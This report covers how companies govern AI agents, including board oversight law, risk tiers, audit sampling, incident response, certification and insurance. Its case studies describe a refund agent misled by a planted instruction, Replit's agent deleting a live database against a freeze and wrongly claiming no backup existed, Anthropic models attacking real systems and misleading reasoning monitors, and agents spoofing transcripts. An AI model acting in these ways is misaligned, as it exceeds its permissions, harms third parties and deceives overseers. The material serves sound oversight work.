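Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that shows them whether the company is obeying the law. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's Supreme Court confirmed that directors can breach this duty either by completely failing to set up such a system or by consciously ignoring the information it provides.

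In either case, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they weren't doing their job. Carelessness isn't enough. Shareholders also have to set out specific facts before they can obtain most of the company's documents through the court, so they often depend on board minutes. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

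*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is the best-known case to get past that first stage. Blue Bell Creameries, which made almost nothing but ice cream, sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. The complaint alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems. It also alleged that managers gave the board some favourable results but withheld alarming ones. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company with one product. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the directors were liable.

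Directors' liability for poor oversight has limits. In 2022, Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a huge hack. The board's reporting on cybersecurity had been weak, but the shareholders hadn't shown that the directors acted in bad faith or linked the weak reporting to any breach of law by the company. A few months later, in a case about McDonald's, the same court held that senior officers also owe a duty of oversight within their own areas.

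Directors are most exposed when an agent does regulated work central to the business and the board minutes never mention it, as could happen at a lender whose agent decides loan applications. The directors of a Delaware retailer with a refund agent would face much less risk. A board that received regular reports and asked about them would probably defeat a claim even if the agent then failed badly, because the courts examine whether directors tried to oversee it, and even a poor oversight system can pass.

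Reports also oblige directors to respond to what they show. If the board papers show the same overdue safety test for three quarters and the minutes record no question about it, shareholders have the start of a case that the directors ignored a warning. Avoiding reports doesn't appear to be safer, although some lawyers might conclude that it is. In *Marchand*, the directors' defence failed because there were no reports.

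### What should reach the board

The retailer's board should decide on a high-tier agent only if the agent's worst plausible day would cost more than the amount that already requires board approval, if its failure could make the company lose a licence or seriously injure people, or if it would be used for something the board has never discussed. The supplier-payment agent, which can pay up to £50,000 an invoice, probably needs the board's approval, but the refund agent doesn't. The directors should also be told about the hiring agent before launch because of its legal class, even though it can't move money.

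Everything else can reach them as six figures each quarter. The numbers here assume that the retailer has 60 agents.

| Figure | This quarter | A question for a director to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in each tier, and undeclared agents found | 40 low, 16 middle, 4 high; 7 found | What could the seven reach? |
| Most that any one agent could lose in a day under enforced limits | £250,000, supplier payments | Who would notice, and how soon? |
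| Middle- and high-tier agents with overdue tests | 3 of 20 | Why are they still running? |
| Serious incidents, total loss and longest time to stop | 2; £14,000; 3 hours | What took three hours? |
| Planted errors that approvers caught | 62%, down from 80% | Which agents depend on those approvers? |
| Middle- and high-tier agents on one developer's models | 17 of 20 | What happens if those models fail for a day? |

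None of these is a score out of ten or a green light, which a manager can keep green by changing what green means. The directors should also have sources other than the executive. Blue Bell's board heard the good news because managers chose what to report. The heads of risk and internal audit therefore need time with the directors without the chief executive.

Evidence on what boards do comes mostly from consultancies that sell advice to them. Deloitte's *Governance of AI* (2025) surveyed 695 directors and executives in 56 countries. Of these, 31% said AI was not on their board's agenda, and 66% said their board had limited or no knowledge or experience of it. EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) reviewed the filings of 80 of the largest US companies and found that 48% mentioned AI risk as part of the board's oversight, up from 16% a year before. This measures what companies tell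 investors, and adding a sentence to a filing takes very little effort. McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025) found that the chief executive oversaw AI governance at 28% of the organisations using AI, and the board at 17%.

GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide, cites a 2024 survey of financial firms by Britain's FCA, in which 72% of firms held executive leadership accountable for their uses of AI and 46% reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. Many firms can therefore name an accountable person, but many of those people may know too little about the AI for their accountability to be meaningful. All of these surveys cover AI in general and predate much of the current use of agents, and none measured whether companies with attentive boards had fewer failures.

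### A central committee or the business units

The retailer could send every decision about agents to one AI committee. Its members would apply the same standards to all departments, notice that 17 agents share a developer, and make the company's few specialists available to every department. They would also have less to gain from a quick launch than the manager who wants the agent.

A committee would struggle with the volume of decisions. If it meets for two hours every fortnight and spends 20 minutes on each item, it can handle six items a meeting, or 156 a year. If each of the retailer's 60 agents needs eight decisions a year, on matters such as new tools, limits and model versions, that makes 480. Decisions would either wait in a queue or get about six and a half minutes each. A committee can advise or veto, but one person still has to sign, because sharing responsibility among ten members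 repeats the problem of putting two names on one line.

When business units hold responsibility, the refunds manager can act the same afternoon, and she knows that many presents are returned in January. She also has a strong incentive to argue for putting her agent in a lower risk tier. Another department might set a looser limit for a similar agent, and neither department would see that both agents rely on the delivery agent's dates. The UK's regime distributes responsibility in this way and has the same weakness in handling risks that several managers share.

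Companies tend to mix central and local responsibility. McKinsey's survey found that organisations often fully centralise risk, compliance and data governance for AI, but more often split technical staff and AI adoption between the centre and the business units. MSD escalates agents with higher levels of agency to a central architecture review. At PwC Singapore, a central team builds and updates the agents, while the use case owner stays accountable for how people use them.

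For the retailer, the centre should run the register, set the rules for tiers and limits, and hold a veto over high-tier launches. The business units should own the agents and answer for the results. The committee then doesn't have to review low-tier agents or routine model updates, so it has time for the supplier-payment agent. No study seems to have compared failure rates under the two models, so the choice rests on these practical arguments. Most of these arguments matter little to a company with five agents, which can give the whole job to one competent manager with veto power.

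## Checking that the framework works and responding when an agent fails

The retailer now has a register, risk tiers, limits, approval rules and named owners. It still has to check three things, each of which needs different evidence: whether the framework has been put in place, whether people and software follow it, and whether it reduces harm.

| Question | Evidence for the refund agent | What remains unknown |
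|---|---|---|
| Does the framework exist? | A written policy, a register entry and a named owner | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Do people and software follow it? | Payments that match the limits, and test results that predate each release | Whether the rules prevent harm |
| Does it reduce harm? | Fewer wrong refunds, or smaller losses, than without the controls | Which control made the difference, if several changed at once |

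Most published evidence shows whether controls exist, but not whether they work. The companies in IMDA's case studies, for instance, describe their controls but not the results. Surveys tend to record whether a company has a policy or process. Documents are easy to count and safe to publish, whereas a company that publishes its breach rate gives claimants' lawyers material to use against it.

### Following agents from the register to the logs

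An auditor can't examine all 60 of the retailer's agents closely every year. Suppose she takes all four high-tier agents, five of the 16 in the middle tier and three of the 40 in the low tier. She draws the last eight at random, because owners asked to suggest an agent will probably suggest a tidy one. For the refund agent, she works through these checks:

| What the auditor does | What would count as a failure |
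|---|---|
| Compares the register entry with the settings in the payment software | The entry gives a limit of £200, but the software allows £500 |
| Finds the test results for the instructions now in use | The tests took place after the release, or covered version 30 when the agent runs on version 31 |
| Picks payments from the payment company's list and looks up the log entry, order record and any approval | A payment has no log entry, or a £350 refund has no approver |
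| Picks an alert and finds out who read it and what they did | Nobody opened it for two days |
| Asks the supervisor on duty to stop payments | The supervisor has to phone the IT department for permission |

She then checks the accounts that opened customer records last month against the register to find any agent that has no entry.

The auditor also has to check whether a recorded approval involved a real review. If a clerk approved a £350 refund four seconds after the request appeared, the log is complete and the retailer has followed its approval rule on paper, but nobody could have checked the claim in that time.

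### What a clean sample can show

Suppose the auditor draws 60 of the refund agent's payments at random and finds no breach. If the true breach rate were 5%, a sample of 60 would still contain no breach about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). So, with 95% confidence, she can rule out only rates above about 5%. At 2,000 refunds a day, there could still be almost 100 breaches daily.

The upper limit on the breach rate for a clean sample is approximately three divided by the sample size, so 300 payments without a breach would give a limit of about 1%. One breach among the 60 would raise the limit from about 5% to almost 8%.

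The calculation assumes that every payment had the same chance of selection. If the auditor sampled 60 payments only from Tuesday mornings, she would have no evidence about the night shift. She also needs a separate sample for each agent. If the supplier agent makes 40 payments a day, a sample of 60 from both agents' payments would include only about one from the supplier agent.

Some rules can be checked without sampling. For example, software can check every night whether each payment above £200 has an approval. The auditor should use her sample for questions that need judgement, such as whether a customer's photograph shows a cracked lid.

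### Figures that reveal failure

The retailer should count the agents it finds outside the register, but a low count could mean that nobody looked. Comparing two searches that use different methods gives a rough idea of how many agents remain hidden. Suppose a search of access keys finds 12 undeclared agents, a search of expense claims finds 10, and six appear in both. The expense search then found half of the 12 agents found through access keys. If it found about half of all undeclared agents, there are about 20 in total. The two searches found 16 between them, so about four are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because both searches would miss an agent that costs nothing and runs under an employee's own login.

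An organisation needs to count how many actions beyond an agent's permission succeeded and how many were blocked by software. If any succeeded, a limit has failed. The number blocked shows how the agent is behaving. If blocked attempts rise from two a week to 30 after a model update, the limits are working, but the owner needs to find out what changed.

Planting errors tests whether approvers are paying attention. In the retailer's board report, the share they caught fell from 80% to 62%. If each figure comes from 50 planted claims, the 18-point drop has a margin of error of about 17 points, so it is just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The retailer should still act on it, because another round of planted claims takes little effort.

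The time needed to stop an agent runs from its first wrong action to its last. It includes noticing the problem, deciding what to do, and waiting for the stop to take effect. In the £150,000 fraud, the agent paid out £18,750 an hour, so stopping it a minute sooner would have saved about £310. A drill at 11 a.m. on a weekday tests only the easy case, so the retailer should also hold one at night without warning.

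Owners can improve all these figures by searching less or planting easier errors. People outside the owner's department should therefore do both jobs.

### Responding when the refund agent fails

Suppose someone repeats the fraud, and this time an alert reaches the night supervisor within 20 minutes.

She stops the payments first because the agent is making one every 38 seconds. The agent can still send emails and read customer records, and any access tokens it already holds stay valid for up to ten minutes. The security team therefore revokes all its credentials and those of any sub-agents.

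The team then preserves the evidence. The *AI Incident Response Framework* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends making forensic copies before containing an incident. If the supervisor spent ten minutes copying files before she stopped the payments, the agent would pay out about another £3,100. Cancelling credentials doesn't destroy evidence, so she can safely do that first. The framework also suggests resetting the agent's memory, which would erase the planted instruction, so the team has to copy the memory before resetting it.

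*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators have the full inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, the exact versions and settings, and a record of what each tool did. The retailer should promptly ask the developer to keep its copies too, since Anthropic, for example, kept inputs and outputs for only 30 days by default when the paper was written. The retailer also has to suspend its 90-day deletion rule for the messages involved.

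Next, staff undo what they can. They ask the payment company to recall recent payments, remove the planted instruction and correct any ticket notes the agent wrote that night, because the returns agent reads them. They can't unsend emails, but they can write to customers who received incorrect ones. People or ordinary software should do this work, since the agent that failed might repeat the mistake while correcting it.

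The retailer has to notify the payment company and its insurer straight away, and the developer once it knows which version failed. If the agent also exposed personal data, the retailer normally has 72 hours to tell the data protection regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The Cloud Security Alliance points out that other companies may already have to report incidents involving AI under EU rules on essential services (NIS2) and on financial firms' technology (DORA).

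To find the cause, Ezell and colleagues look for three kinds of factor. System factors come from how people built the agent, and here include software that let a customer's message enter the agent's memory as policy. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as the fake notice. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, in this case treating a stranger's text as an instruction from head office. The retailer could quickly block the exact wording of the notice, but that would deal only with the contextual factor, and the next fraudster would use different words.

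Finally, the retailer reassesses the agent's tier, as it does after any serious incident, and decides whether to restart the agent. Testers should replay the fake notice and variations on it several hundred times, because the agent might resist a few attempts by luck. The agent can then return to handling 5% of claims, as it did at launch. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a review within one or two weeks that looks for weaknesses in the system rather than someone to blame.

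### What is different when the system is an agent

When an ordinary program fails, an engineer can usually reproduce the failure by running the program again with the same input. A model may respond differently each time, as Microsoft warns in its advice on responding to AI incidents. If the retailer didn't save the agent's output that night, it may never be able to recreate that output.

An agent's explanation of what went wrong may be false, and its records may also be unreliable if it can write to them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. It found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The payment company's list is better evidence than the agent's log because the agent can't edit the list.

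Many incidents involve no intruder for the security team to remove. Kovrr, which sells software for managing agents, argues that agents mostly cause harm by using permissions someone gave them, so the remedy is usually to change those permissions. In such cases, the agent's owner has to decide what the agent should no longer be able to do.

If the retailer can't tell how far a fault has spread, it may shut down far more than it needs to, a danger that Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns about. An accurate register shows the supervisor that the returns agent depends on the refund agent but the meeting-summary agent doesn't, so she can leave the meeting-summary agent running.

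### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with a Replit agent, which writes software from ordinary descriptions. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held live data, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it anyway, Fortune (2025) reported. Lemkin later played down the loss because the app was only a demonstration, though he had lost about 100 hours of work, according to the German technology site heise.

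Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". It was possible because the step of setting limits in software had failed. The freeze was only an instruction, and Heise reported that Replit used a single database for previews, testing and live data, so nothing kept the agent's experiments away from the live records.

Recovery also nearly failed. A backup existed, but the agent reported that there was none, and a less persistent user might have given up. Users need a restore function that works without the agent and that they have tried before an emergency.

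Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its restore function and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. He also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause, according to NDTV. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, which is a much stronger safeguard than an instruction not to.

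But the separation isn't complete. When a user publishes an app, Replit copies the agent's structural changes from the development database to the live one, including any deleted columns and tables. Publishing is therefore an approval checkpoint, but it protects the data only if the user checks for deletions first.

In June 2026, *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, an unsigned website from AI Investigations, still listed the case as having no published investigation. Replit's changes deal with the shared database, but without an investigation, outsiders can't tell why the agent ignored the freeze.

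### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

Replit had given its agent access, whereas Anthropic believed that its models had none. Anthropic was testing how well the models could attack fictional targets, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks deliberately switched off. It told them that they were in a simulation with no internet connection. But a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the connection open, and the models entered the systems of real organisations.

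The failure was in the pre-launch check that a limit holds. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection. Anthropic attributed it to a misunderstanding between the two companies in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and accepted that checking every route to the internet beforehand could have helped prevent the incidents. A month later, it admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence. The retailer would make the same mistake if it read the £200 limit in a supplier's settings but never tested it by trying to pay £200.01.

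Monitoring also failed. The earliest of the three incidents that Anthropic initially disclosed dated from April, but the company did not start looking for such incidents until 23 July, two days after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped from a test. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts from such tests after they finished. Its search covered 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems, about one in 23,500. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six (1 − 0.99^6). Software has to monitor every run to catch rare and serious errors, though sampling works for common ones.

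Anthropic acted quickly once it began its review. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day, found three incidents the next day and contacted Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed the intrusion.

Finding every incident and establishing the cause took longer. The first search missed a set of transcripts, and in August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe.

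Anthropic's first diagnosis was also partly wrong. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because the models' written reasoning described the internet as simulated. In September it concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had reasoned with a bias towards finishing the task and had acted recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model, Claude Mythos 5, carried on attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on what the model said.

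Closing the internet connection would have been enough if the only fault had been a wrong setting. Because the models also disregarded warning signs, Anthropic needed controls that work without their cooperation. Monitors also have to be designed so that a model's reasoning doesn't mislead them. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read models' reasoning after a run missed the Mythos 5 incident because they were misled by reasoning that treated nothing as real. Monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour.

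Anthropic paused its tests and added software that blocks attempts to escape and alerts a person. It asked outside testing companies to confirm before every test that the environment is sealed. Prompts should now say "You should not access the internet" instead of saying there is no access, so that the instruction still applies if access is left on by mistake. In Anthropic's simulation of the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Even at the lower rate, isolation still matters more than the model's judgement.

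### What certificates check

Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate the incidents independently. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. No retailer could demand that much access from a developer, so retailers will usually have to rely on a certificate.

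An organisation can have its AI management system, meaning its policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews, certified against ISO/IEC 42001. An accredited body audits the system in two stages and then audits it again periodically, according to the certification company DQS. ISO (2025) has published requirements for the certifiers, which should make their certificates more consistent.

A certificate can cover a single department, according to AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001*, so the retailer has to check that a supplier's certificate covers the team that runs the agent it is buying. Even if it does, the agent could still pay the wrong customers, because the auditors examined how the supplier manages AI. The certificate is good evidence that a framework exists and some evidence that people follow it.

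AIUC-1, launched in 2025 by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is more relevant to the retailer's question because it covers particular agents. Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) describes a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps and helps the company fill them, then attacks the agent with planted instructions and tries to provoke data leaks, invented facts and unsafe tool calls. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman sells these audits, so its praise for the scheme deserves some caution.

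The security specialist Lenny Zeltser is more sceptical in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The scheme doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The supplier also chooses and pays the auditor. AIUC writes the rules, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies that gave inflated ratings to paying clients before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified unsafe agents. The strength of that incentive depends on how much insurance AIUC sells compared with certificates, and on who ultimately pays the claims.

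AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, which is better than an annual visit, but a developer can replace a model the day after a test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which agent, tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to see the latest quarterly results. The retailer should also ask about fairness, which isn't one of the scheme's six areas.

The terms of a review matter as much as the reviewer's skill. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted METR's review, although it redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions. If a company can veto reviews, the public may see only the favourable ones. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's researchers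 the same access to its systems as employees. Better access helps reviewers find problems, but they also need the right to publish what they find.

### What insurance adds

Insurance compensates a company after a loss, and an insurer that asks hard questions before issuing a policy can also lead the company to improve its controls. But a policy shows only that the insurer accepted the risk at a certain price, and many policies now exclude AI.

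In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policies, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. (This office is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001.) Insurers can add the exclusion to general liability policies to remove cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A general liability policy wouldn't have repaid the retailer's £150,000 even without the exclusion. The exclusion would matter more if the retailer sold its cooking agent in the US and the agent caused a kitchen fire.

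Other policies don't mention AI at all, which could lead to disputed claims, according to Rosanes (2026) in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes one likely dispute, in which the customer blames the agent's developer and the developer says the customer set the agent up badly. The retailer should therefore ask its insurer to confirm in writing whether its policy covers a fraud like the £150,000 one.

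Some insurers sell separate policies for AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* reports that Munich Re guarantees a system will perform to an agreed level, and that Armilla requires continuing checks on the model's quality. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports limits of $2 million to $50 million, with premiums from a few hundred dollars a year to several hundred thousand. The range partly reflects the size of the customers, but insurers also have little claims history to base prices on. A low premium is therefore weak evidence that an agent is safe. Armilla's checks are more useful to the retailer than the price, because they could reveal a fault before it causes a loss.

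### Whether governance is mostly paperwork

Surveys in 2026 suggest that many companies have adopted governance faster than they have tested it. For example, many respondents to a Cloud Security Alliance survey, sponsored by Token Security, had overlooked agents. Roval AI's *When an AI agent causes harm* cites a figure from the accounting and consulting firm Grant Thornton that only 20% of organisations have tested a response plan for AI incidents. In a survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, reported by Insurance Business, one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already suffered losses linked to AI. Some of them could have been describing the same client, so this doesn't mean that one company in five has had a loss.

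All three sponsors sell something that a worried company might buy. The Cloud Security Alliance's result is the most persuasive because respondents who admit finding unknown agents are reporting an actual event that reflects badly on them.

Erin Kenneally, whose company supplies insurers with evidence about AI risk, says that standard cybersecurity controls didn't help in 92% of AI incidents (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). If it is right, the figure suggests that a company can't rely on those controls alone. It doesn't show that the controls are useless. An attack that a control stops never becomes an incident, so a list of incidents contains mostly cases where controls failed or didn't apply.

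It is fair to call a framework mostly paperwork when nobody tests whether what it says holds in practice. Lemkin's freeze and Anthropic's statement that its models had no internet access were both only words. The criticism is much weaker when software enforces the limits, because controls such as Replit's separated databases and Anthropic's blocking monitors can stop an action whether or not anyone has read the policy.

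It is harder to show that governance as a whole, including registers, owners and committees, reduces incidents. Simply comparing companies could even give the wrong answer. Suppose one company has 20 incidents a year and notices four, while a better-governed one has ten and notices nine. A survey would show more than twice as many incidents at the better-governed company. Careful companies may also choose safer uses for their agents, which would make their governance look more effective than it is.

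Pan and Hou avoided these problems in their experiment by running the same tasks under different controls, but they tested only technical controls, not registers, owners or committees.

The retailer can run a similar trial on its own approvals. Every day, it randomly assigns each of the 100 riskiest refunds to one of two approval screens, and a second person checks every decision before any money leaves. If ten of those refunds are wrong each day, about 100 wrong refunds will appear on each screen over 20 working days. If clerks catch 80 with one screen and 60 with the other, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points, so the first screen is almost certainly better. The second check takes about five hours a day, which the retailer can staff for a month.

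The retailer cannot run such a trial for the £150,000 fraud. The fraud has a 5% chance of happening each year, or once in 20 years on average, so a year without one is almost no evidence that the caps and alerts work. To test them, the retailer has to stage the attack itself, using test accounts and the real payment software, and measure how much money would have left before someone stopped it.
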